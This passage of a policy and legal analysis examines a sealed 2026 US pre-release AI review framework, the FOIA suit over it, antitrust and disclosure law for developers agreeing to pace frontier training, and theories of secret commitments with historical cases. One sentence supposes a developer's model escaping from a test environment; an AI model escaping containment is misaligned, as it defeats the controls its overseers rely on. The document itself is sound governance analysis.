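The public knows the contents only through people who attended or heard about these meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees would have limited access to it. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own, which would limit the company's internal use of its new model while the government tests it. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

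#### Objections and the government's reasons

Companies that were not in the discussions complained that they could not decide whether to take part. Industry sources told Semafor that firms might not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. Nolan reports that some smaller developers and developers of open models also feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Secrecy therefore made the framework less effective, since a voluntary review cannot protect people from a model whose developer does not take part.

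Other critics objected to private rules in principle. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told Fortune that oversight belonged in a civilian agency where people could question it. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said that outsiders could not judge the tests or the companies' results. In September more than two dozen groups from the left and right sent the White House a letter asking it to publish the framework, Semafor reports. Signatories of the letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), include Public Citizen, the Project On Government Oversight and R Street.

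The administration has said little to defend itself. The White House official who confirmed that the framework was complete also said that being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast" it to everyone. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House has also argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. This is a good reason to hide test questions and thresholds, but not to hide how a company applies, who reviews the model or how officials choose trusted partners. Critics who accept the need for classified tests make the same distinction in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

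The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier agreements giving a federal standards agency access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency either. The 2026 framework also gives selected partners early access to a product that their competitors can't yet buy.

#### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four federal agencies for the framework's text, the names of participants and the legal authority behind it. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a government software-vulnerability clearinghouse announced in July. It said it was not seeking the classified tests or thresholds. Ten days later, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. *Declaration of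 Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a statement by one of the group's lawyers, quotes the reply.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its proposed order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would have required the agencies to finish their search by 15 September and produce the records by 30 September. The group argued that Congress would soon have to decide whether to extend the liability protections GOLD EAGLE relied on, without having seen the programme's terms. It also argued that information about the framework could go stale within weeks, because officials would apply the rules again each time a developer released a frontier model.

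On 15 September the parties filed a joint report that narrowed the request to four categories of records. On 30 October the government withheld everything it had found, despite an agreement struck with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld document and gives the legal ground for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages:

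| Records withheld | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects classified national security information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret. The government relies here on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations and legal advice.

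The claims vary in strength. The government says it derived the lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists, which are the kind of information Exemption 4 protects. The Exemption 5 claim for the framework itself looks weak because officials had finished the framework and shown it to companies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, told The Daily Signal that final decisions of this kind are "textbook public records".

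Exemption 1 is harder to assess. It applies only to properly classified information, but the June order did not classify the framework, and in August the White House official implied that it was unclassified. The rules allow officials, under stricter conditions, to classify a document after someone has requested it, and judges usually defer to the government on national security. Even so, a judge could ask who classified the seven pages, when, and why the government couldn't release a version without the sensitive lines. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November.

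Every document on the index remains secret, but the index itself shows that officials were already approving partners on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. The government cited only the draft order as the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. It listed no document setting out the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

#### A sealed text with no publication date

The framework is a shallow secret, because the public knows it exists but knows its terms only from what sources have told the press. The public learned in June that it was coming and in August that it existed. Its participants are partly known, because reporters have named companies that attended the briefing and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that his company submitted its Astra model for review. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the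 government nor a developer has to reveal who took part or publish the results.

The compliance record may be the best-hidden part. The federal centre that assesses the safety of AI models has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without the terms or the test results, outsiders can't tell whether a review is strict or just a formality.

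The framework has no known disclosure condition, so publication depends on a court order or on the administration changing its mind, which it could do at any time. Semafor reported that officials told companies in August about plans for a public event to promote the framework, but said they would not release it. The White House Accord of September, by contrast, is public, and the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that this could allow the Federal Trade Commission to act against companies that break their promises.

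The administration could have promised, with little downside, to publish the procedure 30 days after the first covered model was released and the names of trusted partners once their early access had ended, while keeping the tests and thresholds classified. A 24-month delay would be too long for this framework. The limit in the two-state example is a single promise that lasts a year, but officials apply the framework every time a developer submits a model, so two years of decisions would pass before anyone outside could object to the rules.

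## Agreements between AI developers and the law

Competing AI developers may break the law just by agreeing to limit training, whether or not they publish the agreement, although governments can lawfully classify a similar agreement between themselves. Every legal route that would protect the developers involves telling officials about the agreement, and usually telling the public something about it too.

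### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The statement does not commit anyone to a limit. One signatory, John Schulman of the developer Thinking Machines, added that he wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Competition law becomes a problem when companies work together in this way without the government.

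Amodei went further on 12 September, proposing three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, developers would admit independent evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", as quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Finally, governments would seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states. According to a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that companies could limit the computation used in training, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. The 10^27 FLOP ceiling in the worked example is a limit of this kind. Amodei expected legal trouble and wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls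 for AI antitrust exemptions* reports.

Leaders of three rival companies endorsed the essay the same day. Berkowitz (2026) quotes their replies in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI said "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of them named a ceiling or a date in the quoted replies.

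Officials and smaller companies suspected an attempt to shut out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few large companies writing the rules under a waiver. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the administration called "moat-digging". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only established companies could afford to comply with the rules Amodei wants.

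This objection applies more to regulation than to a voluntary ceiling. A rule requiring expensive audits could keep D out of the market, but a promise that binds only A, B and C leaves D free to overtake them. A voluntary ceiling is more likely to harm customers, who would wait longer for better models.

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini made that argument in a federal court in California on 18 September. They sued the four developers on behalf of all paying subscribers (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Korea Times, 2026). They claim that the July statement and the replies of 12 September are evidence of an illegal agreement, though they accept that each company may slow down on its own. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*,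 2026). In November the judge refused to separate it (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026), but that ruling does not settle whether the companies agreed to anything.

### How American courts would judge a pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A developer that slows down on its own doesn't violate section 1, even if it hopes that rivals will follow. Hot Air, a hostile blog, quotes a 30 November post in which Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (*Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026). If Anthropic made that decision alone, section 1 doesn't apply.

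However, courts can infer an unsigned agreement from messages, meetings and behaviour that would make little sense for a company acting alone. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough on its own, which is likely to be the main difficulty for the four subscribers. Competitors may also lobby together, because the Court has protected joint requests to the government since 1961. The July statement looks like such a request, but a promise that A, B and C make to each other is not a request to the government.

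Whether an agreement is legal depends heavily on its type. Courts treat a few types as illegal "per se", meaning that they don't examine the parties' reasons or the effects on the market. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show harm to competition, the defendants can respond by showing a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can then argue that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit.

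An agreement to pause is legally risky under either test. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) points out that competitors who agree to stop developing and releasing products appear to be limiting output. Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In the 1970s a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public.

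The closest American precedent is a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused the largest US car makers of using a joint research arrangement to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution. The companies settled without a trial, so no court decided whether they had broken the law. Their alleged agreement also kept a harmful product on the road, whereas an AI pause is meant to prevent harm. But the department was willing to treat a slowdown in research as a violation, even without price fixing.

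In a criminal case, a company can be fined $100 million or more, and an executive can be sentenced to up to 10 years in prison. Customers can sue for three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

### Why secrecy makes the legal position worse

Publishing an unlawful agreement doesn't make it lawful, because secrecy isn't part of the offence. But a jury may see concealment as a sign that the parties knew they were doing something wrong. Prosecutors generally reserve criminal charges for clear violations, and secret meetings are typical of the cartels they pursue. A company that claims to have acted for public safety would also have to explain why it kept the agreement from the public.

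Secrecy can also extend the deadline for lawsuits. Customers normally have four years to sue, but courts can pause that period while defendants conceal the facts. If A, B and C published an unlawful agreement in month 24, they would start the four-year period and give the plaintiffs their best evidence.

One of the parties might reveal the agreement sooner. Under the Justice Department's leniency policy, the first member of a cartel to confess can avoid prosecution if it cooperates. If B came to regret the limit or suspected that C was about to confess, it would have a strong legal reason to reveal the agreement first, and a confidentiality clause couldn't prevent it from doing so.

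### Whether a pause can be lawful

Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

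- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and calls the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct agreement. But one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- If the companies promise each other to pause, a court may well find the agreement illegal per se.

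The features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. With delayed publication, the sealed text and its cryptographic commitment would also help prove what the parties had agreed and when.

Holland & Knight is similarly cautious. It expects courts to view an agreement between companies to slow development very differently from an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. It doubts that any safety argument could justify an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict output.

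Others think the companies already have enough freedom. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said the company had worked with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and that they needed no waiver to discuss it. Several antitrust experts cited an earlier official statement allowing companies to share cybersecurity information. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Altman also saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

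These views are mostly compatible, because Lehane defends conversations about safety, while Felstead and Holland & Knight worry about promises to hold back products. A could tell B and C how its model escaped from a test environment without promising anything about its next training run. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists other forms of cooperation, including joint testing, shared computing for safety work and common technical standards.

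One confidential arrangement of this milder kind already exists. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement between frontier developers to share information. Felstead notes that very few details of how it works are public. There is no known date for publishing its terms.

A, B and C could still try to defend their ceiling by arguing that it limits an input to research and leaves each of them free to sell as many AI services as it likes. They could also cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to limits on televised college football because sports leagues cannot exist without some agreement between competitors. The developers could claim that safe frontier AI also requires such an agreement. But the Court still struck down the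 television limits. A, B and C already sell AI without an agreement, and plaintiffs would reply that the ceiling exists to delay better products.

Felstead accepts that judges might be more lenient about a monitored pause that begins when a model fails a test, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. The worked example has a weaker justification because its ceiling applies for 12 months regardless of test results.

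### Routes to legal protection

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984, protects joint research. Courts must judge the ventures it covers under the rule of reason. If the parties notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, people who sue them can recover only their actual losses instead of triple damages. Within 30 days of the notification, one of the agencies publishes a notice that names the parties and describes their plans in general terms. The rest of the filing stays confidential.

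That would suit a sealed text, but the Act doesn't protect a pause. It excludes most agreements that restrict the members' other research, as a ceiling on each company's own training would. Holland & Knight also describes the protection for pacing agreements as only partial. A, B and C could, however, use the Act for a joint safety laboratory.

Companies can also request a business review letter to find out whether the Justice Department's Antitrust Division currently intends to challenge a planned agreement, but only before they put it into effect. When the Division replies, it publishes the request and its answer, and it releases the supporting documents within 30 days unless the companies show good cause to withhold some of them. A, B and C could ask it to withhold the ceiling, but the Division would then have to defend an agreement whose main term the public could not see.

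A favourable letter doesn't bind courts, states or customers, and the Division can change its position. In April 2026 its acting head, Omeed Assefi, said he was open to "creative solutions" but would keep pursuing unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The administration's response to the exemption request in October was less encouraging.

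Informal encouragement from officials doesn't give companies immunity from antitrust law. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to raise petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that officials could not excuse a violation without authority from Congress. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. Those talks wouldn't protect OpenAI if it made an unlawful agreement.

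Congress can grant antitrust immunity, and an existing law might be enough. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies that support national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

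The section 708 procedure is quite public. Officials must announce each drafting meeting at least seven days ahead, keep a transcript and send the agreement to Congress. The attorney general must publish a finding that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not reasonably work. The public can inspect the agreement, except for parts that are classified or that another statute keeps secret. The agreement expires after five years. Officials have typically used section 708 to increase supplies, and a court might not accept it as a basis for limiting AI training.

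Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute ordering developers to stop at a set threshold, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. He doesn't expect such a statute soon. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked for legislation that includes a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

| Route | Protection | What becomes public | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research filing | Rule of reason and no triple damages, but not for a ceiling on members' own training | Names and general purpose | Within about 120 days of signing |
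| Business review letter | A statement that the Justice Department doesn't currently intend to sue | The request, the reply and most supporting documents | With the reply, or up to 30 days later |
| Defense Production Act agreement | A defence against federal and state antitrust claims | Meeting notices, the attorney general's finding and the unclassified text | Notices before drafting; the finding before the agreement takes effect |
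| New statute | Whatever Congress grants | The statute, and any orders under it that are not classified | On enactment |

### The European rule

European law also applies if the agreement affects competition in the European Union, even if all three companies are American. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit "technical development". An agreement is exempt if it improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in the market.

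Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. The agreement's text would therefore not become public through a filing, but the agreement would also lack a regulator's approval. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. It was the Commission's first cartel decision that rested only on limits to technical development. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. A, B and C would have a better argument than the car makers, because their agreement would be meant to reduce harm. But they would have to prove that the ceiling benefits consumers and that a milder limit, such as a test-based pause, wouldn't work as well.

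### What investors have to know

If one of the parties sells shares, it may have to disclose even a lawful agreement. A company listed in the United States has four business days to report a binding agreement made outside its ordinary business if the agreement is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company generally has to file the text later as an exhibit, and it can black out terms it treats as confidential only if they aren't material. It couldn't black out the ceiling, because that is the term investors would most want to know.

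Whether a pause is material depends on the company. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic earned more than 80 percent of a recent quarter's revenue from models less than six months old. A one-year limit on larger training runs would almost certainly matter to its investors. It might matter less to investors in Google's parent, which also has a large advertising business.

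A company that plans to list its shares must disclose more. It has to file material contracts made outside its ordinary business, including those signed in the previous two years that have already ended. If A filed for a listing in month 18, it would have to include the pacing agreement even though the limit had expired six months earlier.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing, made before it listed its shares, gives some idea of how much companies disclose. It has 335 pages, nearly a third of them about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It discloses that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from its rival SpaceXAI, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators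 even if other companies don't, but will do the rest of the pacing plan only if the whole industry does. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that it will sometimes slow down even when others don't.

OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, so it could sign a 24-month agreement while still private and then have to disclose it before the publication date. The parties should therefore plan from the start for the possibility that a listing will require early disclosure.

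A non-binding pledge doesn't require the four-day report, which covers only enforceable agreements, but the company still can't mislead investors. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a half-truth can violate the main rule against securities fraud but pure silence doesn't. If A had secretly accepted the ceiling, it couldn't tell investors that nothing prevented it from training a much larger model that year. Securities rules keep properly classified information out of filings, so a ceiling that the government had lawfully classified could stay sealed.

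### What employees may report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP from using a confidentiality clause, or any other contract term or policy, to stop certain employees from reporting certain concerns. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 doesn't give the same protection to an employee who sends the text of a confidential agreement to a newspaper.

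The Act also requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and forbids materially misleading statements about this. They can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger the public, but they must describe what kind they removed and why. If A relied on the ceiling as one of its main safety measures, it would have to word its published account carefully.

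Federal laws protect other employees too. A 2020 law bars employers from punishing workers for reporting suspected criminal antitrust violations to the government or a supervisor. Securities rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to obstruct reports to securities regulators. Trade-secrets law lets an employee give confidential information to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Anyone who believed that A, B and C had formed a cartel could therefore take the text to the Justice Department on the first day.

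The agreement should include this clause: "Nothing in this agreement prevents anyone from reporting a suspected violation of law or a danger to public safety to a competent authority, or requires them to tell the parties first."

### What A, B and C could lawfully keep secret

A careful lawyer would advise A, B and C not to sign the agreement in its original form. American courts might well find it illegal per se, and the European Commission could treat it as a limit on technical development. Announcing the agreement and sealing only the ceiling, as the earlier table suggests, wouldn't make it lawful.

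Each company could choose its own ceiling without anyone's approval if it didn't coordinate the decision with the others. It could keep that ceiling secret indefinitely, subject to the rules on investors and employees. But A would have no promise from B and C, so this wouldn't solve the problem that led them to negotiate.

AI developers could also sign an agreement on joint safety research and file it under the 1984 Act. Their names and the agreement's general purpose would become public within about 120 days. They could keep the detailed terms sealed for 24 months or longer if no securities rule required earlier disclosure. This version needs no advance government approval, but it can't include the ceiling.

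To share a secret ceiling, the companies would need immunity from Congress or an agreement under the Defense Production Act. The president or a delegated official would have to approve that agreement, and the attorney general would have to make the required finding. The names, purpose and dates could be public from the start. Officials could classify the ceiling until month 24 if they had a national security reason. If D were a Chinese developer, officials could argue that D would exploit the number. If D were American, the case would be much weaker, because officials may not classify information to restrain competition. American approval wouldn't exempt the companies from Article 101, so they would need a separate assessment of the European rules.

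The administration is hostile to a broad exemption, so approval is unlikely for now. A, B and C should not agree on the ceiling first and seek permission later, because the agreement itself can violate the Sherman Act even if they never enforce it.

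## Why a party would keep a promise the public cannot see

Even a lawful agreement works only if each party has a reason to keep it. When a promise is public, voters, investors and allies can compare what a leader said with what the leader did. If the text is sealed, they cannot make that comparison until it is published. Before then, compliance depends on what the parties can do to each other and how much they fear what publication will reveal.

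### The audience-cost argument

The theory of audience costs comes from research on threats of war. Leaders in a crisis have an incentive to exaggerate how willing they are to fight, so their opponents have reason to doubt them. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, treats a crisis as a contest of endurance between two leaders, either of whom can attack, give way or raise the stakes at any point. Giving way carries an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

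Because a domestic audience punishes leaders who back down, a leader who keeps escalating in public shows a resolve that a bluffer would find risky to imitate. After enough escalation, the punishment for backing down may also be so severe that the leader would fight over something that wasn't worth a war at the start. In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. He concludes that democracies can signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

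The same reasoning seems to apply to a promise. While the ceiling is sealed, customers and employees can't hold A, B or C to it. Publication in month 24 restores only part of the pressure to keep the promise, because people care less about consequences that are two years away.

### Doubts about the size of the cost

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched the history of crises since 1945 for leaders who paid a domestic price for failing to carry out a threat, and found hardly any. They looked for a public that had opposed military action and then punished its leader for not going through with it. They found no clear case. They give four reasons:

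- Leaders rarely make threats clear enough to trap themselves.
- The public cares more about the results of a policy than about whether the leader was consistent.
- People who worry about national honour do so whether or not the leader made a threat.
- Authoritarian opponents often don't understand the domestic pressure on a democratic leader.

Experiments give different results. In a 2007 survey about hypothetical leaders, Michael Tomz found that respondents strongly disapproved of leaders who made threats and backed down, even after he accounted for respondents' views on the policy itself. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* uses experiments to test whether presidents can control the political cost of backing down, and argues that they can make it very large. Snyder and Borghard reply that a survey draws attention to the broken threat in a way that real news coverage may not. They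 also cite an experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which the cost shrank sharply when the president could point to new information. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) describes it as unsettled whether audience costs exist and how they should be measured.

All these studies concern threats, and Snyder and Borghard note that the theory generally treats promises differently. But the finding about new information probably applies to an AI limit. A developer that exceeded the ceiling would say that a rival was about to overtake it, or that its tests had shown the larger model was safe. If the model then proved useful and harmless, many people would forgive the breach. If it caused a disaster, they would blame the developer whether or not it had made a promise.

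These doubts also weaken the case against secrecy, because if the public rarely punishes inconsistency, a sealed agreement loses less credibility than Fearon's argument implies. Leaders often choose to give up that credibility anyway. Baum (2004), in *Going Private*, examined American behaviour in all international crises between 1946 and 1994 and found that presidents were less likely to speak publicly when national security interests were modest. He argues that publicity makes a bad outcome more politically damaging, and that leaders can't fully predict how the public will react.

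### How private commitments can be credible

*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* reports an experiment in which 1,203 American citizens judged how likely a country was to stand firm in a crisis. Public and private threats both made respondents think the country more likely to stand firm, and public threats had only a slightly larger effect. The respondents weren't diplomats, but the result suggests that a private commitment has some value.

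In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) explains why a private threat can succeed even when the other side doesn't fully believe it. In his model, the leader who receives the threat also has a domestic audience that would punish a public concession. Secrecy prevents that punishment, so a weaker threat can be enough. His example is the Alaska boundary dispute, in which President Theodore Roosevelt privately let British ministers know that he was prepared to send troops. The British member of the tribunal that settled the dispute in 1903 sided with the Americans, and Britain didn't have to yield to an open ultimatum. For an AI agreement, this helps to explain why a government might accept a limit in private, but not why it would still observe the limit a year later.

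A better reason to keep the promise is to protect the parties' relations on other issues. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that private statements carry information because making a threat can damage relations on many other issues, which gives a state that cares little about the dispute a reason not to make one. Breaking a private promise can do similar damage. If C exceeded the ceiling, A and B might stop sharing security warnings with it, even if the public didn't know why.

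Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, argues that secrecy itself can make a reassurance credible. When a leader secretly reassures an enemy despite strong opposition at home, the enemy can punish the leader by exposing the talks, and the secret might come out by accident. A leader who was not serious would have less reason to take that risk. Yarhi-Milo tests this on Richard Nixon's secret assurances to China's leaders in 1972 and the secret talks between Israeli officials and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the Oslo agreement of 1993. Nixon privately told the Chinese that he would not support independence for Taiwan, which would have angered many of his conservative supporters.

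This mechanism punishes a leader for having made the promise, whether or not the leader kept it. It deters a breach only if the partner stays silent while the leader keeps the promise and reveals the promise if the leader breaks it. A publication date weakens this deterrent. If the text will be published in month 24 anyway, a threat in month 23 to reveal it has almost no effect. Announcing on the first day that the agreement exists, as recommended in the earlier table, also leaves the partner less to reveal. The partner can still reveal the breach, so a drafter should make sure the partner has proof of it and permission to disclose it.

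Cheating is also harder to do in secret. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, point out that a state that pursues a hostile policy while appearing friendly has to monitor its officials and restrict what they tell each other, which makes the policy less effective. A developer that broke the ceiling would have to hide months of work on about 100,000 chips from many of its own engineers, or trust them not to talk.

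Those insiders can act as a small audience. Research on military disputes suggests that most autocracies generate audience costs about as well as democracies do, provided that elites can see a leader's failure and act together to punish it. A company's board, or the few hundred people who know the ceiling, may be able to hold the company to its promise in the same way. That depends on whether they would object to a breach, since some of them might profit from it.

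### Secret alliances before 1917

Governments have often accepted promises that the public couldn't see, especially in the secret alliances that were common between 1870 and 1916. Kuo attributes the concentration in that period to what he calls portfolio consistency. A state with one secret alliance has a reason to keep the next one secret too, because if it makes a public alliance with another partner, the first partner may conclude that it matters less to the state.

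*The logic of secret alliances* (2025) gives a different explanation, a model in which states form secret alliances when they are uncertain whose interests match theirs. After the Second World War, the division into two blocs reduced that uncertainty, and nuclear weapons made public alliances more valuable as a deterrent, so secret ones almost disappeared. The model also implies that secret alliances weaken the deterrent effect of public ones. Today's AI industry, with several leading developers and uncertain loyalties, looks more like the world before 1914 than the Cold War. Outsiders may find a public AI accord less credible if they suspect its signatories have hidden deals with each other.

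In *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub used data on secret alliances to measure how much states knew about their own strength that their rivals didn't. Conflict was more likely when states had more of this private information, which fits the theory that wars begin when each side expects to do well. A secret AI limit hides restraint instead of strength, so the likely mistake is to overestimate rivals. D might think A, B and C are moving faster than they are, and speed up.

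These studies show how common secret alliances were and what followed from them, but not how often states kept their secret promises. That is harder to measure because allies have to act on their promises only if a war starts. Secrecy also made it easier for states to promise different things to different partners. In 1902 Italy, which was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary in the Triple Alliance, secretly assured France that it would stay neutral in a war that Germany provoked. Each party to a sealed AI agreement should therefore ask the others to declare in writing that they have made no conflicting promise.

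### The Jupiter missiles

The secret part of the Cuban missile crisis settlement is the best-documented case of a government keeping a promise that the public did not know about. The United States had 15 nuclear-armed Jupiter missiles in Turkey, within range of the Soviet Union. On 26 October 1962, Nikita Khrushchev implied in a letter that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The next morning he also demanded that the United States remove the Jupiters. That day, Soviet forces shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba and killed the pilot.

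President Kennedy accepted the first offer in writing and answered the second orally. His brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that evening. In *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962), Dobrynin reported that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty over Turkey and needed four to five months to withdraw the missiles. But the president couldn't discuss this publicly. NATO had formally decided to place the missiles there, and Robert Kennedy said that announcing their removal would tear the alliance apart.

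The Americans attached a penalty to disclosure. In an account reprinted by the National Security Archive, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy later wrote that Robert Kennedy was to tell Dobrynin that any Soviet reference to the assurance would make it "null and void". Bundy counted nine Americans who knew of the message and believed that none of them told anyone else.

Khrushchev tried to get the promise in writing by describing it in a confidential letter to the president. Robert Kennedy handed the letter back on 30 October. According to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), Kennedy confirmed the understanding but said that such a document might surface one day and do "irreparable harm" to his political career. He offered his word, and pointed out that the president had kept an earlier oral promise to withdraw American soldiers from Thailand. Dobrynin took the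 letter back and advised Moscow to respect the president's wish for secrecy.

This closely fits Yarhi-Milo's argument. The Soviet leadership could hurt the Kennedys by revealing the deal, and Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador so. But he also returned the letter, which deprived the Soviets of their best evidence of the deal. In an agreement with a sealed text, each party keeps such evidence.

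#### Hiding the deal

The administration had to explain why it was removing the missiles. It told others that the crisis had convinced the president he didn't want them there, an explanation Bundy called accurate but incomplete. *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* describes how Turkey's defence minister warned that the withdrawal would damage confidence in the United States. In Italy, which also had Jupiters, Henry Kissinger found that almost everyone in the leadership believed there had been a deal.

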